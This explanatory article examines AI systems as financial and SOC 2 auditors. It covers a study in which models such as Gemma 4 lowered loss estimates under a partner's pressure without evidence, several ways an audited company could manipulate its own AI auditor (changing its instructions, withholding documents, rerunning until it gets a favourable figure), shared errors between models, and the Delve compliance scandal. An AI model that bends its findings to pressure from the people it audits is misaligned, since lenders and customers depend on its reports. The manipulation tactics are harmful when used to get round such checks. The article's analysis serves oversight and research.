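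Two smaller models with downloadable weights did much worse when the request came from the partner. Google's Gemma 4 31B lowered its estimate in all 38 trials and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B in 43 of 48. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were also less steady when somebody inside the firm wanted a higher, more cautious figure. They raised their estimates in 25% of trials for the partner and 19% for the colleague, compared with 4% when the message only asked them to confirm or revise. For the partner's request, the rate ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 50% for Claude Haiku 5.5. An overly cautious estimate is less likely to mislead a lender, but the models still made these changes without evidence.

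Hints about careers had the opposite effect from the one a dishonest client would want. The CFO's hint was that the company would soon be recruiting an associate controller and that the senior associate would have a good chance if the audit went well. After reading it, the models referred the matter to a more senior member of the firm in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 of 742 when the CFO mentioned an office move instead. The partner's hint about promotion divided them:

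| Model | First estimates at management's figure, of 48 | Escalated after the CFO's job hint | Escalated after the partner's promotion hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 89% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 37% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8 | 63% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10 | 100% | 3% |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 16 | 3% | 9% |
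| Qwen3.8 27B | 0 | 98% | 45% |

Wang's explanation is that the models behave alike where professional rules are explicit and differ where the rules leave room for judgment. The ethics code is clear about jobs with a client and vague about promotions.

On the surface, people have done worse in comparable experiments. In the studies Wang reviews, a partner's instruction led staff auditors to sign off on a higher balance for a materially misstated account, and pressure from clients reduced the corrections auditors proposed. Partners whose pay depended on keeping clients asked for smaller corrections. But a peer's advice made no significant difference, and auditors who felt intense pressure from a client sometimes became stricter.

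The comparison is indirect because Wang tested no people, and the human auditors faced stronger pressure. Their superiors told them to take a specific improper action, while the partner in Wang's messages only disagreed and asked for another look. Wang also tested only one task and one configuration of each model.

A real CFO would also give reasons for objecting. In AuditFraudBench, models let most of management's misleading explanations pass, so a plausible explanation may succeed even when a bare objection fails. A CFO who knew how these systems behave would leave out the job hint, since its main effect is to get the conversation reported.

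An AI auditor at an accounting firm normally escalates findings to a manager or partner, who may be under pressure to keep the client. The AI can make a finding harder to overlook, but the person who decides what to do about it has the same conflict of interest as before.

### When the audited company runs the AI itself

Nobody at the software company needs to argue with its AI auditor, because the company controls how the model runs.

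The model's instructions are the easiest thing for the company to change. Wang warns that a model's resistance to inducements is worth little if a user can remove it with a simple prompt. The company could tell the model to accept management's explanations unless a document contradicts them. It could also choose a weaker model and send it messages in the role of the engagement partner, a tactic that worked on Gemma 4 every time.

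The company could also withhold documents without changing the model's instructions. Suppose a customer signed a payment plan in October and cancelled it in December. If the company supplies the plan but not the cancellation, even a model unaffected by pressure will set aside too little for bad debts.

Wang's results also suggest how many reruns a favourable answer might take. As the table shows, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave management's figure in 8 of 48 first estimates, before anyone had pressured it. If every run has an independent one-in-six chance, ten runs have about an 84% chance of producing that figure at least once. The chance of getting it for all six accounts in a single pass is about 1 in 47,000. But a company that reruns each account separately and keeps the answer it likes needs only about 36 runs on average, which would cost less than $300 even at $8 a run.

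The chances probably differ between accounts. If all eight of those estimates came from the same account, rerunning the other five would achieve nothing. The trick also takes more runs with better models. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 1 in 48, ten runs would succeed about 19% of the time and a hundred runs about 88%. Claude Opus 5.5 never produced management's figure in 48 runs, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

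### Fixed procedures, logs and outside operators

One remedy is for the company and its customers to agree in advance on the model, the instructions, the list of documents and the number of runs. Repetition could then even become an advantage, since no company could afford nine human audits. If Claude Haiku 5.5 ran nine times on an account and the procedure took the middle estimate, a one-in-six error rate would produce management's figure less than 1% of the time, provided the errors were independent.

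But the customer still has to take the company's word that it followed the procedure. The company can also prepare for a procedure it knows in advance. Gujarat's plants knew when their auditors were coming and could have turned on their pollution controls for the day, so it mattered that the repeat measurements were unannounced.

Running the AI auditor on a service that logs every run and shows customers the log would help with the first problem. The retail chain would know whether a pass was the only attempt or the best of ten. The company could still practise elsewhere, since anyone can download an open-weight model, and Wang ran three of them on a single graphics card. Practice wouldn't improve its luck in the official run, but the company could learn which documents to leave out and how to word an explanation, and the official log wouldn't show that it had practised.

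The third remedy is to have an outsider operate the system. The outsider would write the instructions, get bank balances from the bank and take invoices directly from the company's systems, so the company couldn't choose what information the model received. This is the best of the three remedies, and it amounts to hiring an outside auditor again, though perhaps a much cheaper one.

It also brings back the original conflict of interest. If the software company picks and pays the operator, operators will compete for its business, and one way to compete is to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat were even though they were certified outsiders. An AI auditor may even make leniency easier to hide. A human partner who wants to help a client has to persuade a team, but an operator can make every client's audit a little more lenient by changing a sentence in the instructions.

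The Gujarat reforms would suit AI audits well. A customer group or a regulator could assign operators at random, pay them from a pool and have a second operator repeat a sample of the audits. The main obstacle to repeating human audits is the cost, which AI greatly reduces. The second operator would have to collect the evidence again, as the engineering colleges did when they took new readings. If it only reran the audit on the same documents, it would catch the first operator's lenient instructions but not missing records, and a similar model might repeat the first one's mistakes. Somebody would also have to set up the pool, and a retail chain that gets its SOC 2 reports free has little reason to do so.

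### Investors and technology partners

An outside operator has owners and suppliers as well as clients, and American accountants have spent much of 2026 arguing about these relationships. State law and AICPA guidance require CPAs to own a majority of any firm that signs audits. Private-equity investors get around this with an "alternative practice structure", in which the CPAs keep the signing firm and the investors buy into a related company that sells tax and consulting work. By early 2025, at least 11 of the 30 largest US accounting firms had private-equity backing, according to the Wisconsin Institute of CPAs' notice *AICPA considers revising independence rules*.

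Investors in accounting firms give auditors new reasons to be lenient. A private-equity fund may own dozens of companies, and the accounting firm it backs could audit one of them. The fund also wants to sell its stake at a profit, usually within a few years, so it has a reason to discourage the firm from upsetting large clients. Munter (2022) warned in *Auditor Independence and Ethical Responsibilities*, a statement published by the SEC, that this focus on returns could create incentives that conflict with the independence rules. He added that a firm's safeguards might stop working when the first investor sold its stake to another.

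The same money can pay for AI. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* notes that these investment structures can fund new technology but can also put independence at risk. Hohl's office is examining whether the current independence rules still work as investors buy into accounting firms and as auditors and their clients adopt AI. He has said he has no immediate plans for new rules.

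Technology partnerships can create a conflict of interest even when no investor is involved. US rules generally bar auditors from going into business with a company they audit, though they may buy its products as ordinary customers. According to NYSSCPA, the New York accountants' society, Hohl sees a complication when an audit firm's business partner isn't an audit client but relies on one to deliver the service. For example, an accounting firm might develop its AI auditor with a software company that runs it on a cloud provider's servers. If the firm also audits the cloud provider, its product depends on a company it is supposed to judge impartially. The largest accounting firms audit many of the big technology companies, so they will probably face this problem often.

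The AICPA's ethics committee proposed new rules on alternative practice structures in December 2025. The law firm Winston & Strawn, in *AICPA Proposes Significant Changes to Ethics Rules Governing Private Equity Investments* (2026), called them the most significant regulatory development for firms with these structures since the committee's first guidance in 2000. The Texas CPA society, TXCPA, supported the draft overall in *PSC Comments on Proposed AICPA Code Revisions Addressing Alternative Practice Structures* (2026), but asked for clearer wording so that firms would apply it consistently to every kind of attestation. The New York society, NYCPA, was less supportive in *Comments on Professional Ethics Division Exposure Draft*, questioning the need for such a long and prescriptive document.

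Human auditors may well do better with a short statement of principle and some discretion, but Wang's results support giving AI auditors the longer document, since the models were most consistent where the rules were explicit.

The comments led the committee to reconsider parts of the draft. In August it discussed barring an accounting firm's attestation clients from investing in the firm, according to Journal of Accountancy's *PEEC to continue discussions on alternative practice structures*. Such a ban would stop an AI developer from investing in the firm that audits its accounts. Christina Ho, a former PCAOB board member, thinks the AICPA should hear more from technology companies, according to Cohn (2026) in *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence*. These companies know best how their partnerships with auditors work, but they also have a stake in how strict the rules are.

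O'Bannon's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Revised Ethics Guidance for Alternative Practice Structures* (2026) reported that the AICPA was asking for comments on the revised guidance by early November. The PCAOB is under similar pressure. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) described dozens of letters urging it to put AI and private equity at the top of its agenda.

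## Shared errors and forged evidence

An auditor with no stake in the result may still miss the same errors as the client. Suppose the software company uses an AI model to keep its books, and the model records setup fees as revenue immediately when it should spread them over the term of the contract. If the accounting firm's AI auditor runs on the same model, it may well read the contracts the same way and conclude that the books are correct.

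### How much a second check adds

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, model how much such a check is worth. If the company's system misses an error with probability *p*A and the auditor misses it with probability *p*B, the probability that both miss it is

*p*A·*p*B + *ρ*·√(*p*A(1 − *p*A)·*p*B(1 − *p*B))

Here *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one missing an error doesn't make the other more likely to miss it, and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors.

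If the company's system and the auditor each miss 20% of errors, the system lets 20 of every 100 through. When their misses are uncorrelated (*ρ* = 0), the auditor catches 16 of those 20, and both miss 4. At *ρ* = 0.5, the auditor catches 8, and both miss 12. At *ρ* = 1, the auditor misses all 20.

Hiring more auditors with the same weakness doesn't help much. In the model, *n* auditors count as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. At *ρ* = 0.5, nine auditors count as 1.8, and the total stays below two however many are added. The formula comes from survey sampling, where a pollster learns less from five members of one household than from five strangers.

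The effective number describes how much information the auditors' combined answers contain. It doesn't give the chance that they all miss an error, which depends on why their misses are correlated. Ghanem and Al-Bander work through an example where each auditor misses 10% of errors and the correlation is about 0.44. If there are some errors that no auditor can catch, nine auditors together still miss about 4.6%, about the same as three. If errors only vary in how hard they are to catch, nine auditors miss only 0.9%. Tests on pairs of auditors can't distinguish these two situations.

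### Measured correlations between AI models

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation for nine AI models from seven families. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct.

The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Rewording the instructions made little difference,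 and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Kohli's models are now old, but better models still seem to share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers couldn't identify the cause. Accurate models tend to fail only on hard cases, but this doesn't seem to explain the shared errors, because the correlation barely changed after adjusting for how hard weaker models had found each case.

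The weaker models mostly made different mistakes from the strong ones. A mixed panel of six strong and five weak models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the six strong models alone. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the three models above were right 93.3% of the time on their own. Adding a poor auditor for variety can therefore make the result less accurate.

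Choosing an auditor built on another developer's model may also help less than it appears to. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) paired 15 models and used each model's internal activity to read its verdicts on whether statements were true. Pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models accepted the same false statement 8.9% of the time in cross-family pairs, close to the 9.8% in same-family pairs. With another way of reading the verdicts, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

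Making one auditor more accurate can reduce shared misses more than lowering the correlation between the two auditors' misses. If each auditor misses 20% of errors and the correlation is 0.36, the formula gives 9.8% as the share of errors that both miss. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one auditor with one that misses only 10% reduces it to 6.3%.

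A buyer can't always tell which products share a model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the AI company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for shared errors that needs no answer key. They gave two models a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both statements, they have made the same mistake, because one of the statements must be false. The test doesn't catch two models that both accept the false statement and reject the true one, so it would pass a pair of auditors that were consistently wrong.

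None of these experiments involved an audit. Judging sentences is very different from tracing revenue through a ledger, and nobody has yet measured how often a client's AI and an auditor's AI miss the same accounting error. The correlation in audits could be higher or lower than 0.39.

### Grading an audit's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, which components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. They designed the grades for audits of AI systems but also apply them when the auditor is an AI.

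| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the two sides share | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited system or its operators | Same model, instructions and tools | The audited system itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, but some shared tools or hosting | The operator or the technology provider |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited party pays | Different developer and tools, at most the same cloud | A provider that fabricates records before anyone signs them |
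| 3 | Someone whom a third party appoints and pays | No AI component | Only someone who breaks the security hardware |

The audit's overall grade is its lowest grade, because a company seeking an undeserved clean report needs only one weakness. An outside firm that the software company hires gets a 2 for control, because the company pays it. If the firm's AI auditor comes from the same model family as the AI that wrote the company's invoices, the firm gets a 0 for shared components, which makes the overall grade 0. A firm that won't disclose its model can get at most a 1 for shared components. Whatever the grade, Ghanem and Al-Bander want a named person to sign the opinion.

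Their paper also estimates detection rates, which need more caution than Kohli's measurements. In one example, an internal audit team uses an AI from the same family as the audited system and relies on the provider's logs. The paper estimates that this team would find and report 5.9% of the missed faults that left any trace in the logs. This assumes that 90% of the AI's misses share a cause with the audited system's and that the team reports 60% of what it finds. Other plausible values gave estimates from 2.0% to 15.7%. For models from different developers, the paper assumes that 46% of misses share a cause. This assumption has some empirical basis because it derives from Kohli's results, though those came from a different task.

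Under the same assumed values, using the lowest grade as the overall grade can rank a stronger audit below a weaker one. An internal team with an unrelated system and tamper-proof records would catch and report at least 52% of the faults in every category the model covers, but its overall grade is only 1. An audit graded 2 on every scale would catch and report 46% in its worst category. The percentages are too speculative to rely on, but a buyer should ask for all three grades. An outside firm running the client's own AI model would catch only about 9% in its worst category, so hiring an outside firm may be worth little if it uses the same AI.

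### Whether human reviewers and established firms differ more

People also miss the same hard cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

Kohli's data suggest that people's errors are still less alike than those of AI models. Ten human labels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, while the models' correlations on the same tasks were 0.33 to 0.39. The human figure is an estimate that treats all the labellers as interchangeable, and it may be too low for auditors, who study the same standards and often start from last year's file. None of these studies measured the correlation between a human reviewer's errors and those of the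 client's AI, which would be the most useful number.

Established firms may offer less variety than their number suggests. The four largest all use AI agents, and only a few developers make the best models. If the firms build on the same models, a company that changes its auditor could find that the new one misses the same errors. A firm might also be slow to notice what its tools miss. Ghanem and Al-Bander also point to a UK regulator's review of the country's six largest firms, which found that none formally monitored how its automated tools affected audit quality.

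Shared blind spots matter most to a lender with many borrowers. A lender to 200 software companies, for example, can expect a few bad loans a year if the companies' auditors make scattered mistakes, and it can set interest rates to cover the losses. But if every AI auditor misreads the same clause in subscription contracts, dozens of borrowers may have overstated revenue at the same time.

A simple program that recalculates the ledger by fixed rules, or a person who rereads the contract, could catch errors the client's AI missed, because neither relies on an AI model. Even a fixed-rule program can repeat a mistake, though, if it reads the same faulty data. A new audit firm can use these methods, and it could easily share fewer errors with its clients than an old firm that uses their model.

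### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Auditors with completely different blind spots will still reach the same wrong answer if they all believe the same forged document. Wirecard, a German payments company, had claimed to hold €1.9 billion in escrow accounts, in which a trustee holds money on someone else's behalf. On 22 June 2020 it announced that the money was missing, according to ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. EY had given Wirecard clean opinions for a decade.

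For several years Wirecard said that a trustee in Singapore, Citadelle, held the money at a local bank, OCBC. According to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, EY didn't check the balances directly with OCBC between 2016 and 2018, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from Citadelle and Wirecard. Fortune (2020) reported that OCBC later said neither Wirecard nor Citadelle had ever had an escrow account there.

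The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) describes how EY came close to the truth in March 2016. When EY asked Citadelle to confirm Wirecard's balances, a director replied in writing that the firm held no money for Wirecard. EY asked Wirecard to clarify, and Wirecard's head of accounting answered that the reply covered only "direct cash" and not "trustee cash". The same day, Citadelle wrote again to confirm €150 million. Oliver Bellenhaus, a Wirecard executive, later testified that he had made fake bank statements, which Citadelle sent to EY. The verdict in the Munich trial is due on 14 January 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard* (2026).

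A Singapore court has sentenced the Citadelle director to ten years in prison for 13 false confirmation letters covering more than €1.1 billion, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026). He said he would appeal. The court found that he issued the letters to maintain business relationships, including with Wirecard executives. His brother, who ran another company, had signed seven letters to Wirecard without checking the bank balance, according to the force's *Director Convicted And Jailed Four Weeks For Failing To Use Reasonable Diligence* (2024).

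EY has said that Singapore's bank secrecy laws required it to rely on the trustee, and that even the most robust procedures may not uncover such an elaborate fraud. Alexander Geschonneck, who led a special audit of Wirecard for EY's competitor KPMG, told German MPs that his team's work was "not rocket science", according to the NZ Herald. If secrecy laws do prevent an auditor from checking with the bank, the auditor can still decline to give an opinion.

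Citadelle was a third party, so a letter from outside the company is not enough. The auditor has to ask whoever actually holds the money and, as the accounting professor Hansrudi Lenz told the Financial Times, control how the confirmation is delivered. More AI auditors wouldn't have solved this problem, because even unrelated models could all have read Citadelle's later letters and agreed that the cash was there.

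### What AI has changed about forgery

Wirecard's forgers worked without generative AI, which took time and some skill. Jogani writes in *Audit in an AI World* that a model can now copy a bank's letterhead from one scanned example, produce a statement whose transactions add up to an invented balance, and draw a convincing screenshot of an online banking page. Jogani works for Thomson Reuters, which sells an electronic confirmation service, so he has an interest in stressing the danger.

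AI probably changes auditors' work more by making forged transactions match than by improving forged letterheads. A forger who invents a year of sales needs invoices, delivery notes and bank entries that agree, and used to risk getting a date or total wrong. An AI model can write the whole set and check it for contradictions. AI auditors can compare documents cheaply, but agreement between the documents proves little if one program wrote them all.

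Calling a supposed customer may not expose a forgery either, because the people on a call can be faked. In January 2024, an employee at the Hong Kong office of a British engineering firm joined a video call with AI-generated fakes of his finance chief and several colleagues. He then made 15 transfers totaling about $25.6 million.

So far there is little evidence that audit clients are forging more documents. In City AM's *AI-enhanced deception*, the head of MHA, a London-listed accounting firm, said the firm hadn't seen a widespread increase in clients deliberately supplying false data, although finance teams increasingly use AI to draft explanations and accounting papers. This is only mildly reassuring, because a firm can't count forgeries it doesn't detect. Esther Mallowah of ICAEW told City AM that auditors may need to watch clients generate key evidence, for example by exporting a report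 from their accounting system.

### What a digital confirmation proves

With an electronic confirmation, the auditor sends a question through a network that has verified the bank's identity, and the bank replies without going through the client. A digital signature can show that the reply came from the holder of the bank's signing key and that nobody has changed it since. The auditor no longer has to judge whether a letter looks real, so better forgery tools don't help a forger much.

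But a reply can be false even when it comes from the stated sender. Citadelle did send its letters, and a secure network would have delivered them unaltered. The network would have helped only if EY had used it to ask OCBC.

A true reply can also be incomplete, which Ghanem and Al-Bander summarise as "integrity is not coverage". They describe a company that records digital fingerprints of web pages to detect changes. At 74 addresses its tool had stopped at a limit of about 8 megabytes, so a valid fingerprint could cover only the start of the page. Similarly, a bank may confirm that the software company had $400,000 in its account on 31 December. Unless the auditor asks about loans and later transfers, the bank might not mention that the owner lent the company the money on the 30th and took it back on 2 January. The bank also cannot know about debts to other lenders.

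For many claims in a SOC 2 report, the auditor has no outside source, such as a bank, to check with. If the software company says it removed a departing employee's access on the same day, most of the evidence is in its own systems. Ghanem and Al-Bander's top grade for evidence would require those systems to run on hardware that certifies which program produced each record. This would make the log much harder to fake, but if a manager entered the wrong departure date, the hardware would still certify the resulting log.

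An AI auditor can probably send confirmation requests and match the replies as well as a person can. But if the software company operates the AI, the company can withhold inconvenient replies, and the signatures on the others won't show that any are missing. An outside operator avoids this problem if the banks and customers are willing to reply.

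## Who checks the auditor, and what went wrong with SOC 2 reports

An auditor's independence and fresh perspective are worth nothing if the auditor never did the work. A retail chain that reads a SOC 2 report can't tell whether the auditor tested every control or only wrote that it had, so the chain depends on someone else to inspect the auditor. In the United States, four kinds of bodies inspect auditors and certifiers, but only two of them cover SOC 2 reports.

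| Who checks | What they look at | When | SOC 2 reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State boards of accountancy | Licences of CPAs and their firms | Mostly after a complaint | Yes |
| Peer reviewers | A firm's quality controls and a sample of its finished work | Usually every three years | Yes |
| PCAOB inspectors | Audits of US-listed companies and of brokers | Yearly for the largest firms, at least every three years for the rest | No |
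| Accreditation bodies | Certification bodies that issue ISO certificates | At regular intervals | No |

The PCAOB's inspections are the most independent of these checks because the PCAOB employs its own inspectors and chooses which audits they review. Accreditors also see the work first-hand by observing some of a certification body's audits.

A state board can take away a firm's licence, which would end its attestation business. But boards rely heavily on complaints, and the people who rely on an audit report, who have the most reason to complain, haven't seen the auditor's files. The audited company knows more about how much testing the auditor did, but it has little reason to complain about an auditor who gave it a clean report.

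In a peer review, one accounting firm examines another's work. The reviewed firm normally chooses and pays the reviewer, much as the software company chooses and pays its auditor, although the bodies that run the programme can reject a poor review. Reviews are also three years apart, so a firm that signs 1,000 reports a year will have signed 3,000 by the next review, and the reviewer will examine only a few of them.

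### Platforms that bring auditors their clients

Many small companies now find their SOC 2 auditor through the vendor of their compliance software. According to a February 2026 feature in Journal of Accountancy, some vendors' marketing hints that these referrals lead to thousands of reports a year, and vendors promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours, though SOC 2 examinations never use that term.

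Referrals add a conflict of interest to the usual one. An auditor who gets 300 clients a year from one platform depends far more on the platform than on any one client. The platform has promised its customers a quick and painless result, so an auditor who keeps finding problems is bad for its business. The Journal of Accountancy warns that others may question a firm's independence if it accepts unrealistic deadlines or if the platform promises clients favourable outcomes. Sean Linton of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group adds that a CPA can be liable for false claims that a third party makes on the CPA's behalf.

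### What Delve sold

Delve was one of these platforms. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023 to build it. They soon joined Y Combinator, a well-known start-up programme, and the company reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Their selling point was that AI agents would gather the evidence and write the paperwork, so a company would be ready in days instead of the usual months.

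*The Delve Scandal*, Sherry's article in the business magazine Inc., reports that an anonymous former client published a long investigation of the start-up on 18 March 2026. The investigation, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), accused the start-up of faking compliance for hundreds of customers.

DeepDelver's employer had bought Delve's service. Delve first offered a SOC 2 report for $15,000. When the buyer threatened to go to a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems. At $30 an hour, the penetration test alone would have used up the whole fee. DeepDelver says the employer only ever got an automated scan.

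According to DeepDelver, the work was mainly clicking "accept". The platform supplied finished security policies, a list of ten risks and minutes of board meetings that never took place. A public "trust page" listed the company's security measures before the company had done anything, and more than half of those measures never existed. When some employees missed their training and device checks, Delve allegedly marked the checks as passed. Delve also told the company that none of its clients had ever failed an audit.

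DeepDelver found almost no AI in the product. A chatbot gave general advice, and another tool answered about 70% of customers' security questionnaires by drawing on the inaccurate policies. Many of the "integrations" with other software were just places to upload screenshots. If this is right, the case is little evidence of how well AI can audit.

DeepDelver was an unhappy customer, so it isn't a neutral witness. It had also adopted policies it knew to be false and kept quiet when the tool gave DeepDelver's own customers false answers. Readers have to take its account of the sales calls on trust. Its claims about the reports are easier to check because it posted links to copies of the reports.

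### The leaked reports

In late December 2025, an email to several hundred Delve clients warned that a spreadsheet linking to their draft audit reports was open to anyone on the internet. DeepDelver and some other clients searched the text of 575 leaked files, 494 of which were SOC 2 reports.

DeepDelver searched the 494 reports for one sentence about security software on employees' devices and found it in 493. Two other clumsy sentences appeared in 492 and 493. *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a blog post by WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software, gives the best-known version of the finding, that 493 reports were nearly identical, but the test was narrower than that. The device sentence comes from the company's description of its own systems, which an adviser may legitimately help write. A shared template there is lazy, and perhaps inaccurate, but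 it doesn't show that the audit was fake.

The auditor's part of the reports is more damaging. Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type 2 reports, which cover a period of time. DeepDelver found the same tests and conclusions in all 259, including the same missing verb in "because there no security incidents reported". All 259 also listed the same four controls as impossible to test because the events that would trigger them had supposedly never happened. According to the reports, no company had a security incident, a significant change in key staff or a departing customer.

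That is very hard to believe of 259 companies. Suppose each had a 95% chance of losing no customers during the period, which DeepDelver puts at three months. If the companies were independent, the chance that all 259 kept every customer would be about 2 in a million. Even if each had a 99% chance, it would be only 7%.

The fourth control was cyber insurance. According to the reports, the auditor couldn't test it because no cyber incident had occurred. But an auditor can test this control by asking for the insurance policy, so a careful reader should have noticed that the explanation made no sense.

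DeepDelver also alleges that some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had supplied a signature, a description of the company or a diagram of its network. In a few rows of the spreadsheet, somebody had typed nonsense such as "sdf" in place of a company's name, and the same nonsense appeared in the drafts. This suggests that a program was filling in a template. The 494 files therefore probably include some trial runs, so the number of real clients affected may be a little lower.

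The report on Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a Nasdaq-listed company, stood out because Duos Edge had written its own detailed description of its systems. The tests and conclusions were still the standard ones, and they covered only security, although Duos Edge claimed the audit covered all five SOC 2 subjects.

According to DeepDelver, Delve told one client that its drafts were only a starting point. DeepDelver compared drafts with published reports for several companies and found that the auditor had added only a digital signature. The post claims that this is true of every company in the spreadsheet, but it shows only a few examples.

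DeepDelver estimates that more than 99% of Delve's recent clients went through two firms, Accorp and Gradient. Delve called its auditors American, but DeepDelver describes both firms as Indian businesses with little more than postal addresses in the United States. It also says that a Gradient director offered a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate together for under $2,000. Accorp has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the blog Development Corporate. An office in India is not evidence of bad work. What matters is whether a licensed accountant tested anything before signing. The leaked files don't directly show what the auditors did, but they make it hard to believe that anybody read the conclusions closely.

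### Delve's denial and its break with Y Combinator

Delve began denying the charges before DeepDelver published them. A few days after the December email, Kaushik wrote to clients that the email's claims were false and that their reports were still valid. DeepDelver says that clients who asked specific questions got phone calls, promises of new features and boxes of donuts.

On 20 March, two days after the investigation appeared, Delve denied conducting audits or issuing fake reports. It said that only independent licensed auditors issued the final reports, and that customers could use their own auditors. TechInformed reports that four days later Delve offered its customers free new audits and penetration tests.

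Delve's defence describes how the work is supposed to be divided, and it may be accurate, since Delve didn't sign the reports. But the defence doesn't explain why the drafts already contained the auditors' conclusions. If the auditors did independent work and then kept Delve's wording in every case, their working papers would show that work. Publishing a few of those papers, with the clients' permission, would have been a much stronger reply.

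Y Combinator then removed Delve from its directory. Kocalar called this "parting ways", and in a video released on 3 April the founders blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", The Tech reported. By then DeepDelver had also accused Delve of passing off another start-up's open-source code as its own. WeMoral thinks this accusation turned many onlookers against the company, so Y Combinator may not have based its decision on the audits alone.

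### The breaches at LiteLLM and Context AI

On 24 March, the day Delve offered the free audits, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free tool that lets programmers use more than a hundred AI models through one interface. People were downloading LiteLLM about 3.5 million times a day. The malicious versions stole passwords and access keys. They were online for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026).

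The attackers got in through Trivy, an already compromised security scanner that LiteLLM used when preparing new releases. TechInformed lists three weaknesses that, by LiteLLM's own account, made the damage worse. LiteLLM hadn't locked Trivy to a specific version, it kept permanent release passwords where the scanner could reach them, and it ran separate jobs in a shared environment.

TechCrunch reported two days later that Delve had handled LiteLLM's security certification. On 30 March, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would get a new SOC 2 report and a new ISO 27001 certificate with Vanta, another compliance platform. He added that LiteLLM was looking for independent auditors, but he didn't mention Delve.

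Context AI was the next Delve customer in the news, in connection with an attack on Vercel. Hackers had entered Vercel's internal systems by abusing an employee's Google account. A Context AI spokesperson confirmed that the company had been a Delve customer, according to TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident*. After the March reports, Context AI had moved to Vanta and hired an audit firm, Insight Assurance, for new examinations.

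The LiteLLM attack also hurt companies further down the supply chain. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, confirmed a breach that came through LiteLLM (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Lawsuits followed within days. One filed on 1 April named only Mercor, according to Compliance Hub, but another also named Delve and BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM. The law firm Hausfeld filed a class action in the federal court for Northern California on 21 April, according to its page *Mercor Data Breach*. This appears to be the suit that WeMoral lists as naming Delve. These filings contain only the plaintiffs' allegations, so they don't establish that the audits were fake.

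### What a breach after an audit proves

Two well-known breaches among Delve's customers in one spring don't prove that Delve's reports were worthless, or show that its customers were less secure than other companies. Well-run companies suffer breaches too, and Delve claimed more than 1,500 customers. If 2% of careful companies have a serious breach in a given year, about 30 out of 1,500 would. Finding out whether Delve's customers were less secure would require comparing breach rates among similar companies with different auditors.

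A breach should still lower a customer's confidence in the company, by an amount that depends on how good the earlier audit was. Take the 100 software companies from the first example, 70 with sound controls and 30 without, and suppose that 2% of the sound ones and 6% of the others have a breach each year. A clean report from the competent auditor left a 4% chance that the company was unsound. A breach raises that to about 12%, so a single breach is weak evidence against a company that a careful auditor has passed. If the auditor passed everybody, the report gave the customer no information, and a breach raises the chance from 30% to 56%. These rates are invented, but the pattern would hold for others.

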